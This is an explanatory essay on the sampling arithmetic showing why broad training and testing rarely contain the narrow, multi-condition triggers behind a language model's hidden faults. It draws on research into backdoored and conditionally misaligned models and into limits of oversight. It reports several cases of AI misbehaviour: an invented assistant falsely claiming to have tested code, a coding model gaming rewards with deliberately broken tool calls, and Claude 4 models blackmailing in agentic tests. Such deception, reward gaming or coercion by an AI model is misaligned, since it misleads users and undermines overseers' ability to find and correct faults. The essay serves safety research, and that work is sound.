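# Why broad training data misses narrow triggers: the sampling arithmetic

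## What a narrow trigger is and how training contexts are chosen

Developers shape a large language model's behaviour by training it on examples, which are always a small sample of what the model will read once people use it. A model can therefore behave well on everything its developers try and still behave badly when a few ordinary circumstances coincide. Training corrects such a fault directly only if the same circumstances coincide somewhere in the training data. The likelihood of that depends on how developers choose the data, and can be worked out with fairly simple probability.

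A hypothetical coding assistant can open files and run commands. Its one fault is that it sometimes claims to have tested its code when it has run nothing. This happens only when five conditions hold at once: the user wants help with a program, the conversation is in a language other than English, the standing instructions ask for short replies, an open file contains dates, and a command has timed out earlier in the session.

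None of this would strike anyone as odd. Programming alone accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University. Suppose that each of the other four conditions holds in one conversation in ten, independently of the rest. Each is common because it asks only one thing of a conversation. But every condition added to the list throws out nine tenths of the conversations still standing, and the five together hold in 0.042 × 0.1⁴ of them, or about one in 240,000. (Real conditions are seldom independent. Timed-out commands mostly turn up in programming sessions, so the true figure for a list like this would be higher.)

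Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a simpler version of such a fault. They trained a model to favour redistribution in its answers only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The training data also included near misses, prompts that resemble this combination but don't meet it, and the model learned to answer these normally.

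Narrow faults also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on recipes. A fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those were fish dishes. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary test questions. But when the researchers set the questions at sea, for example by making the user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a milder fault, in which models reject true facts because the question comes in a particular format. They trace such behaviour to incidental patterns in separately assembled batches of training data, and found miscalibrated behaviour of this sort in commercial models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

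### Contexts, triggers and hits

A *context* is everything the model receives before it answers: instructions, conversation, files and tool results. A *trigger* is the condition on the context under which the model misbehaves, and a *conjunctive trigger* requires several conditions to hold at once. A *planted trigger* is one that researchers train into a model to study it. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, the year stated in the context determined whether the model wrote secure code.

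The *trigger probability*, p, is the chance that one context drawn from a stated distribution satisfies the trigger. Writing D for the distribution and T for the set of contexts that satisfy the trigger,

p = Pr(x ∈ T), with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define a related probability, that the model's *output* has some bad property when the input comes from D. This equals the probability that the trigger holds if the model misbehaves exactly when the trigger holds.

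The probability of a trigger depends as much on the distribution of inputs as on the trigger itself. If a Portuguese software firm that wants short replies uses the invented assistant, three of the five trigger conditions hold in every session, and the trigger's probability rises from one in 240,000 to one in a hundred without any change to the model. Wu and Hilton argue that very rare inputs matter partly because a shift in the distribution can make them much more likely, especially if an adversary chooses the shift.

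The *sample size*, N, is the number of distinct contexts drawn independently for training or testing. A *hit* is a sampled context that satisfies the trigger.

### What reinforcement learning can correct

In reinforcement learning a model produces answers and receives scores for them. One step runs as follows. The training system draws a context x, the model writes an answer y, and a judge assigns a reward r. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a well-rewarded answer becomes more probable in that context and a badly rewarded one less so. In the simplest form of the method, the update over N contexts points in the direction

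(1/N) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest. The sum has a term for each sampled context and no term for any other. If none of the xᵢ satisfies the trigger, nothing in the sum penalises the triggered behaviour.

Sampling a triggering context once may not be enough, because the judge scores the answer the model gave, and that answer may be fine. The fish-recipe model answered the fishing-trip question acceptably about eleven times in twelve, so a single sample would usually give the judge nothing to penalise.

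A better judge doesn't help with this. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings), or a debate in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human or simulated human picks the winner. Debate is meant for tasks too hard for people to check unaided. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. If training brings both debaters close to their best possible play, and several other assumptions hold, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε of cases.

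That bound applies to an average, so a model can misbehave on a narrow trigger and still satisfy it. With ε at one in ten thousand, the invented assistant could misbehave every time its trigger appears and use only about 4% of the allowance. Buhl and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to low-stakes settings, in which serious damage takes many bad actions, and assume that training continues on deployment contexts so that the error rate does not drift. For high-stakes uses, they suggest that developers may need a method for finding contexts in which the model behaves badly, which would change what the judge evaluates.

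Training can still change how a model behaves at a trigger that never appeared in training, because the same weights produce every answer. *Spillover* is a change in triggered behaviour caused by training on contexts without the trigger. It can be helpful or harmful. For example, a model that learns to report honestly on its English-language work may do the same in Portuguese, or it may learn to be honest only in English.

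### Four ways of choosing contexts

The simplest choice is a fixed prompt set, which developers collect once. Training on it a second time adds no new contexts. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports training on a random subset of 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes using 80% of the same collection. The 14,000 conversations yielded around 50,000 training examples, but for a trigger that depends on a conversation's language or standing instructions, N is nearer 14,000, because these rarely change from one turn to the next.

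Developers can instead design a distribution and draw from it at random. They write templates, have a model invent scenarios, or build simulated workplaces. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. They write that coding models mostly learn in simulated environments, and that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

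A designed distribution gives probability zero to whatever its designers left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap at Anthropic. In training the Claude 4 models, nearly all the reinforcement-learning environments meant to teach harmlessness were chats in which the model called no tools. The models later took harmful actions, including blackmail, in fictional tests where they acted as agents with tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had rewarded this behaviour by mistake, but concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The invented assistant's trigger includes a timed-out command, which a chat-only distribution never produces, so p = 0 and even ten billion draws would miss it.

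*Usage-weighted sampling* avoids that problem by drawing contexts in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Cursor uses it in production to train its Composer model. In each training cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and produces a new version. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues similarly draw user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, but they use them to test new models rather than train them.

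Under usage-weighted sampling, p is the share of real use that satisfies the trigger, so a fault that is rare in use is also rare in training. If the draws come from live traffic, the first hit in training is also the first time a user suffers the fault, and the user has to notice it. Filtering the traffic before training can also remove the cases that matter. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were never penalized. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

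The remaining method, *targeted search*, chooses each new context based on the model's outputs or internals on earlier ones. Adversarial training is the familiar form, which Wu and Hilton describe as searching for inputs that produce undesirable outputs and adding them to the training data. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) poses a harder version of the task, which is to start from a context A where the model behaves innocuously and find a related context B where it would behave maliciously. A candidate for B is easy to check by running the model and reading the output, but in January 2025 Irving, Bloom and Korbak wrote that none of the approaches they were considering for finding one worked yet.

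### Broadening and targeted search

*Broadening* means making the training distribution larger or more varied without using information about where this model fails. Targeted search uses that information to choose contexts. The two are easy to confuse because both add unusual contexts to the training data and can be described as "more diverse data".

One way to tell them apart is to imagine swapping the model for another with a different trigger, and running the same procedure again with the same random numbers. Broadening would produce the same starting contexts as before, whereas a targeted search would wander off somewhere else, because the new model's responses would steer it there. (In a long session the model's own earlier actions become part of the context, so later contexts differ between models anyway. That alone doesn't steer anything towards a failure.)

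Steering toward a trigger requires a *partial signal*, a measurable change in the model when only some of the trigger's conditions are met. Haselhorst and colleagues found something like it in their two-condition model. They trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 WildChat prompts, then measured how far the two still differed on other prompts. On one of their two measures, prompts that met the trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above it. Someone who didn't know the trigger could follow a gradient like that toward it, but random draws would make no use of it, however varied they were.

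In practice, developers often combine broad sampling with targeted search. After Claude 4, Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied instructions to its harmlessness environments while leaving the users' requests unchanged, and agentic misbehaviour fell substantially. Sampling from this broader distribution involved no search, but Anthropic decided to add tools after an assessment had found its models misbehaving in agentic tests. That decision was a single, coarse step of targeted search, made by people. It worked for a fault that the assessment could detect, but a fault with a trigger probability of one in 240,000 would probably not have shown up in the assessment to guide Anthropic's staff.

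### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that broad training leaves narrow triggers in place rests on three premises.

1. *Rarity.* Under the distribution that training draws from, the trigger probability is so small that N draws will probably contain no hit.
2. *Blind draws.* The choice of contexts does not depend on where this model fails.
3. *Weak spillover.* Training on contexts without the trigger does little to the triggered behaviour.

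If all three conditions hold, the model comes out of training with its fault more or less intact. The effect of rarity and blind draws can be calculated, since a distribution, a trigger and a sample size determine the chance of missing the trigger. The answer will be wrong if p is wrong, and for real triggers people usually have to guess p. How far a lesson learned in one context carries into another can't be calculated from p and N, so weak spillover can only be established by experiments on models.

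The evidence so far is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which made them misbehave broadly, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the code, such as a request to format the reply as a Python string.

Kutasov and colleagues got both results within one project. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test scenarios, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The best test-like data brought the rate down to about 1%, using about 85 million tokens. They did as well with three million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, though these involved no tools and looked much less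 like the test. Resemblance to the failing context evidently did not predict well which training would transfer. Anthropic reports a similar transfer from single-turn chats to agentic settings in models that had first gone through an added midtraining stage before the final fine-tuning.

The advice result does not refute the claim that spillover to narrow triggers is weak, because it concerns a wide fault. The model misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relevant training, which left the model to fall back on habits from pretraining. Training on good advice can plausibly supply what was missing. A conjunctive trigger sharpened by near misses is a harder case, because the model has already learned to behave well when the trigger is almost met, and more examples of good behaviour outside the trigger may teach it nothing new.

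## The probability that a training sample contains a given trigger

Whether training includes a trigger depends on p, the probability that a single context contains it, and N, the number of contexts sampled. In a stricter version of the example, with conditions chosen to give round numbers, the invented coding assistant misreports its testing only when the user writes in Portuguese, the standing instructions cap replies at fifty words, the program is a spreadsheet macro, an open file contains dates from before 1970, and two commands have already timed out. If each condition holds in one context in 100, independently of the others, then p = (1/100)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one context in ten billion.

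### At least one hit

A single draw misses the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

Pr(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, which makes (1 − p)^N very nearly e^(−Np). That gives a form that is easier to use:

Pr(at least one hit) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The product Np is the expected number of hits. The chance of at least one hit is roughly Np when Np is well below 1. For the five-condition trigger and a million contexts, Np is 10⁻⁴, so the sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger.

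To be 95% sure of at least one hit, a developer needs e^(−Np) = 0.05. That means Np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so N ≈ 3/p. For the five-condition trigger this comes to 3 × 10¹⁰ contexts. At a thousand tokens each they would run to thirty trillion tokens. (Drawing 1/p contexts, which may sound like enough, gives only a 63% chance.)

The table gives the chance of at least one hit for several trigger probabilities, including 1 in 240,000, the probability of the assistant's original, looser trigger.

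| Trigger probability p | N = 10⁴ | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁸ | N = 10¹⁰ | N for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 1 in 240,000 | 4.1% | 98.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7.2 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

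Published prompt sets tend to fall towards the left of this table. The 14,000 WildChat conversations in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* would have a 5.7% chance of containing the looser trigger and about a 1 in 700,000 chance of containing the stricter one. Test sets are often smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with the billions that deployed models process every day.

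These probabilities are for a single trigger fixed in advance. A sample large enough to contain it will usually still miss some of the other triggers a model might have.

### What a clean sample establishes

The same equation gives an upper bound on p when a test finds no failures. Suppose a developer tests a model on N independent contexts, and that, for now, the model always fails on the trigger and the developer always notices. If p were above 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

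Doctors use the rule of three to bound the risk of complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or no complications at all, in their series of keyhole operations. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit on the risk is 3/n. Three hundred operations without a complication are therefore compatible with a risk of one in a hundred.

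The limit for a subgroup depends on its size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, recommends applying the rule separately to groups such as patients of one age or sex. The same applies to groups of contexts. A million clean contexts bound the overall failure rate at three in a million. If only 10,000 of them are in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese speakers is three in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

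N clean contexts cannot push this limit below 3/N, however well the model behaves. For the five-condition trigger, a million clean contexts give a limit 30,000 times higher than the true probability. That limit is correct, but it would also hold for a much rarer fault. Wu and Hilton point out that when the probability of a behaviour is far below 1/n, the failure rate in n samples is almost always zero, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. But in use, at a billion contexts a day, the five-condition trigger fires about once in ten days, while a trigger with probability 10⁻²⁰ would fire about once in 270 million years.

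### When the conditions depend on one another

Multiplying five frequencies together is valid only if the conditions are independent. In general,

p = Pr(C₁) × Pr(C₂ given C₁) × Pr(C₃ given C₁ and C₂) × …

where C₁, C₂ and so on are the conditions. Each factor is the share of the contexts still in play that also meet the next condition. If each of the last four conditions holds in one in ten of the contexts that have met all the earlier ones, and no longer in one in 100, p rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶. A million contexts then contain a hit with probability 63%. If each holds in half of them, p is about one in 1,600.

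The probability p can't exceed that of the rarest condition, because the full combination can't be more common than any one of its parts. Here that limit is one in 100, which p reaches if the five conditions always occur together. If any two conditions are incompatible, p is zero.

Conditions can also become correlated because users differ. Suppose that a Portuguese software firm accounts for one context in 10,000. Its staff write spreadsheet macros and always ask for replies under fifty words, so three of the five conditions hold in all its contexts, and each of the other two holds in one in 100. The firm alone then contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ to p, a hundred times the figure for all users calculated by assuming independence. At a billion contexts a day, the trigger would fire ten times a day. The firm would be hard to notice from the frequencies of the individual conditions, because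 it adds no more than a hundredth of a percentage point to any of them.

Engineers met the same effect when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. They hoped that different versions would fail on different inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in experiments this made systems more reliable, but much less so than if the failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. If two versions each fail on a random 1% of inputs, both fail together on 0.01%. If all the failures fall within a hard 2% of inputs, where each version fails half the time, both fail together on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

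Developers can check for dependence only up to a point. In a million contexts, any two of the assistant's five conditions should coincide about 100 times if they are independent, so developers would notice a strong link between them. Any three should coincide about once, and any four probably not at all. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, raise this problem for systems that rely on separately written versions of a program. At the failure rates such systems need, experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently, because counting joint failures takes the same impractical amount of testing that assuming independence was meant to avoid.

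An estimate of p made by multiplying frequencies may be wrong by several powers of ten, and in most cases it is probably too low. When the true p is higher than the estimate, training is more likely to hit the trigger than expected, but more users will also encounter the fault.

### Repeated and near-identical contexts

Training usually makes more than one full pass, or *epoch*, over a prompt set. Ten epochs over a million contexts take ten million training steps at one context per step, but N is still a million because every epoch repeats the same contexts. If the five-condition trigger is absent from the first epoch, it is absent from the other nine too, so the chance that training includes it stays at 1 in 10,000.

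Extra epochs produce new answers to the same contexts, which matters if the set already contains a triggering context and the model misbehaves on it only sometimes. If a triggering context has the fish-recipe model's failure rate of 8.7% and the model answers it 16 times, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.913¹⁶, or about 77%. This assumes that training doesn't change the failure rate between answers.

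Contexts that resemble each other cause a milder version of the same problem. A developer might generate a million contexts from 1,000 templates, each fixing the language, the standing instructions and the type of file. For a trigger that depends only on those features, the sample size is 1,000. The expected number of hits is still Np, where N is a million, but the hits come in batches of about a thousand, so most samples have none and a few have many.

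If a trigger depends on a conversation's language and has a probability of one in 14,000, treating the 50,000 WildChat training examples as independent would put the chance of a hit at 97%. Counting the 14,000 conversations instead gives 63%.

### How many hits correction needs

One hit may not correct anything. There is no general figure for the number of hits that would, since it depends on the model, the training method and how firmly the behaviour is established. The cost of any chosen number is easy to calculate, though. When p is small, the number of hits follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = Np, so

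Pr(fewer than k hits) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

Setting k to 10 and this probability to 5% gives μ ≈ 15.7. Ten hits on the five-condition trigger therefore need about 1.57 × 10¹¹ contexts, a little over five times as many as one hit needs.

Two more things have to happen before a hit leads to a correction. The model must misbehave, with probability m, and the judge must catch it, with probability c. If m and c are the same for every hit, the chance that a random context leads to a penalty is p × m × c. If m is again 8.7%, the judge catches four failures in five, and the model gives one answer per context, it takes about 2.3 trillion contexts to get at least ten penalised failures with 95% confidence. At a billion contexts a day, that is more than six years of traffic.

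In practice m is not the same for every context. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that many queries have a small but non-zero one, often below 1%, including some that the model usually refuses. If the model gives one answer to each of n queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ),

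where mᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The simple hit formula is the special case in which the elicitation probability is 1 inside the trigger and 0 outside it. Real behaviour can be blurrier than that, and some of the blur helps a developer, because a model that occasionally misbehaves outside its trigger gives a judge more opportunities to catch it.

The developer can compensate for the judge's errors with a larger sample if c is 80% for every failure. But a judge may miss the same kind of failure every time. One that reads only the assistant's final message can't detect that no test ever ran, so c is zero for that fault and a larger sample doesn't help. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, similarly advises reviewers of trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients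 they studied and for how long.

False alarms also matter, at least when people have to read the flagged answers. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, ten billion contexts produce on average one real failure of the five-condition kind and a million false alarms.

### Training volume and deployment volume

Under usage-weighted sampling, training and deployment draw from the same distribution, so p is the same in both. What matters then is how many contexts each draws. Let D be the number of contexts the model meets in deployment. Training misses the trigger with probability e^(−Np), and the trigger fires at least once in deployment with probability 1 − e^(−Dp). If the two sets of draws are independent, the chance that both happen is

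e^(−Np) × (1 − e^(−Dp)).

This is small for common triggers, which training hits, and also for extremely rare ones, which never fire. In between it has a peak. Writing r for the ratio D/N and setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at p = ln(r + 1)/D, where the chance is

(r/(r + 1)) × (r + 1)^(−1/r).

| r = D/N | Highest chance that the trigger fires in use but is absent from training | Expected firings in deployment at that p |
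|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 94.5% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 6.9 |

These are the worst cases over all values of p, so the chance is lower for most triggers. But when r is large, the peak is broad. At r = 1,000, the chance stays above 90% for every trigger expected to fire between about 2.3 and 105 times in deployment.

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, citing CNBC, gave a company figure of more than 3 billion a day when ChatGPT had about 700 million users. The total has probably grown since. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the user count had passed 1 billion, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption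 has expanded* (2026) found that people use the product more often over time. Many of these messages belong to the same conversation and share its language and instructions, so a billion contexts a day is a reasonable round figure for a product of this size.

At that rate, a model trained on a million contexts reaches r = 1,000 on its first day in use. Over a year, the five-condition trigger would fire about 36 times, and the chance that it fires at least once without having appeared in training is about 99.99%. A company that trains on its own live traffic, as Cursor does, faces a lower risk. If it trains on about as many contexts as the new version will process before the next update, r is near 1, and the chance that a given trigger is absent from training but fires in use is at most 25% per cycle.

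The peak formula applies when a trigger's probability is known, but usually it isn't. Littlewood and Strigini consider the unknown case for ordinary software. If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t = t₀, this is one half, so the program has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

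If we count contexts instead of hours and start from the same ignorance, then after N clean draws the chance that the fault appears somewhere in the next D contexts is about D/(N + D). With r = D/N, that equals r/(r + 1), or 50% when r is 1 and 99.9% when r is 1,000. This kind of ignorance spreads belief evenly over all failure rates, so it gives very little weight to very low ones, which a developer might have good reason to expect. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but they reply that if a developer starts with a more favorable belief, the confidence comes from that belief and the test has added little to it. In one of their examples, an observer who is willing to test for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure has to believe the claim more or less from the start.

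Both calculations assume that use doesn't change. Jones and colleagues note that a developer can narrow the gap between test queries and real ones by collecting data from a trial release, but that this doesn't account for changes over time. If the Portuguese firm signs up after the training data has been collected, p in deployment rises, but the training sample won't help find the new cases, however large N is.

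### The parallel in safety-critical software

Butler and Finelli worked through much of this arithmetic at NASA decades ago. If a program fails on each input with a fixed probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. They applied this to a flight-control system that reads ten inputs a second and whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, which requires p to be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

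Training resembles testing with repair more than testing alone, because each failure that comes up leads to a change. Butler and Finelli also consider this case, using an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight-control standard, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

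Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing exposes frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are increasingly rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

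The hit formula produces this pattern. If a model has three faults with trigger probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰, and a single hit is enough to remove each, then after a million contexts the first fault is almost certainly gone, the second has a 90% chance of remaining, and the third has a 99.99% chance. The model's average failure rate has dropped by a factor of about a thousand, but the model probably still has two of its three faults. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do.

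Cheaper computing has since made larger tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found its basic message still valid. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on how much testing someone can pay for. But they noted that when simulation makes long tests affordable, other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. The same doubt applies to a judge used to grade a language model's answers.

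The parallel is weakest when it comes to repairing faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) attribute part of the difficulty to the discontinuity of digital systems, in which specific, non-obvious combinations of events cause failures and good behaviour on one input is little guide to behaviour on another. In language models, however, training on some contexts can change behaviour on others. Hitting the trigger therefore takes 3/p contexts, but training on a smaller number of other contexts could in principle remove the fault.

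## How many contexts it takes to cover every possible trigger

The calculations so far were for one trigger chosen in advance. A developer doesn't know which trigger a model has, or whether it has one, so to be safe the training contexts would have to include every trigger the model might have. Covering every conceivable trigger is hopeless, but it is easy to work out how many contexts would cover all triggers with a given number of conditions.

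Suppose that k features describe a context, such as the user's language, the length limit in the standing instructions and the type of file, and that each feature takes one of v values. A *t-way combination* fixes the values of t features and leaves the others free. The assistant's stricter trigger is a 5-way combination: the language is Portuguese, the length limit is fifty words, and so on. The number of t-way combinations is

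C(k,t) × v^t,

where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t features from k. With 50 features of ten values each, there are about 212 billion 5-way combinations, and any of them could be a trigger. If a feature's values are equally common, each condition holds in one context in v, so v = 100 corresponds to the 1-in-100 conditions of the assistant's trigger.

### Covering arrays

Each context contains one combination for every set of t features, so it covers many combinations at once. With 50 features, that is 2.1 million 5-way combinations. Software testers exploit this with *covering arrays*, sets of test cases in which every t-way combination appears at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten on/off switches. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, but six tests are enough to try every pair of switches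 in all four on/off combinations.

A covering array needs at least v^t rows, because any t features have v^t combinations of values and each context shows only one of them. For pairs of switches this minimum is four, but the best array for ten switches needs six. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) reports that arrays that reach the minimum exactly are rare.

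Good designs come close to the minimum. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. It has 10²⁰ possible settings and about 48 million 4-way combinations. Covering all the combinations takes at least 10,000 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

Designing an array gets harder as the number of features grows. The better methods keep a record of every combination still to cover. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018) point out in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* that this record has 18.8 billion entries for 6-way combinations of 54 three-valued features. Some combinations are also impossible in real contexts. For example, a command can't time out in a chat that has no tools. Serra and colleagues note that forbidding some pairs makes finding the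 smallest array NP-hard, even when every feature is an on/off switch, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Covering every trigger with random contexts

Random contexts need no such record. Suppose that a developer draws every feature's value independently and uniformly. A given t-way combination then appears in one context with probability 1/v^t, and N contexts all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N, which is at most e^(−N/v^t). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Adding up over all the combinations gives

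Pr(some t-way combination is missing) ≤ C(k,t) × v^t × e^(−N/v^t).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk the developer will accept, and solving for N gives

N = v^t × (ln[C(k,t) × v^t] + ln(1/δ)).

That many random contexts will include every t-way combination with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives this number for 50 features and δ = 5%, alongside the number needed to include one given trigger with the same confidence.

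| Values per feature, v | Conditions, t | Possible triggers | Minimum for any design, v^t | Random contexts to hit one given trigger | Random contexts to hit every trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.8 × 10⁷ | 32 | 95 | 670 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |

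The second row has 212 billion possible triggers, but covering them all takes only about ten times as many contexts as covering one, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of triggers. Doubling the number of features to 100 adds just 12% more contexts. The v^t term has a much larger effect. Going from ten values per feature to 100 multiplies the number of contexts by about 140,000. At a thousand tokens each, the 4.1 × 10¹¹ contexts in the last row would total about 400 trillion tokens. A million contexts would cover only one in 10,000 of that row's possible triggers.

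Much of the extra factor of ten comes from covering the last few percent of combinations. In the second row, the first 300,000 contexts cover 95% of the combinations, and covering the remaining ten billion or so takes another 2.6 million contexts. Sarkar and Colbourn found the same pattern for 6-way combinations of 16 three-valued features. The first thousand random rows covered about as much as the first thousand carefully chosen ones, and careful choice helped only after that. Kuhn and colleagues' device would need about 207,000 random tests, compared with 20,000 chosen ones. A tenfold reduction is useful, but no design can cover every combination in fewer than v^t tests.

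### The limit on any fixed distribution

The uniform distribution is only a convenient choice, and a developer might hope to find a better one. Take M triggers that are mutually exclusive, so that no context satisfies two of them. Under any distribution their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/M or less. N independent draws miss that trigger with probability at least

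(1 − 1/M)^N.

Five features with 100 values each can be combined in 10¹⁰ ways, and each context matches only one combination. So for any distribution the developer samples from, some five-condition trigger has at least a 99.99% chance of never appearing in a million draws. Hand-picking the contexts doesn't help much, because a million contexts can cover at most a million of these triggers, which leaves at least 99.99% of them uncovered.

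Reweighting the distribution makes some triggers more likely to appear and others less likely. If a developer broadens a training set from ten equally common languages to 100, a trigger that needs one of the 90 new languages becomes possible, but a trigger that needs one of the original ten becomes ten times less likely to appear in each context. To keep the original chance of including that trigger, the developer has to collect ten times as many contexts.

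Collecting more data is a slow way to reach rarer triggers, because the number of contexts needed grows in proportion to a trigger's rarity. Adding one 1-in-100 condition makes a trigger a hundred times rarer, so covering it takes a hundred times as many contexts. The assistant's trigger requires 3 × 10¹⁰ contexts, and a sixth condition of the same kind would raise that to 3 × 10¹².

This worst-case argument proves that some trigger goes uncovered, but the model may not have that trigger. If real faults tend to involve few conditions, or to cluster on certain features, a developer can concentrate on those cases and do much better than the worst case. Software engineers have the longest record of checking whether real faults follow these patterns.

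### Why broad coverage works for software

Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large data-management system that NASA was developing. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Across all the systems, combinations of four to six conditions were enough to trigger every failure.

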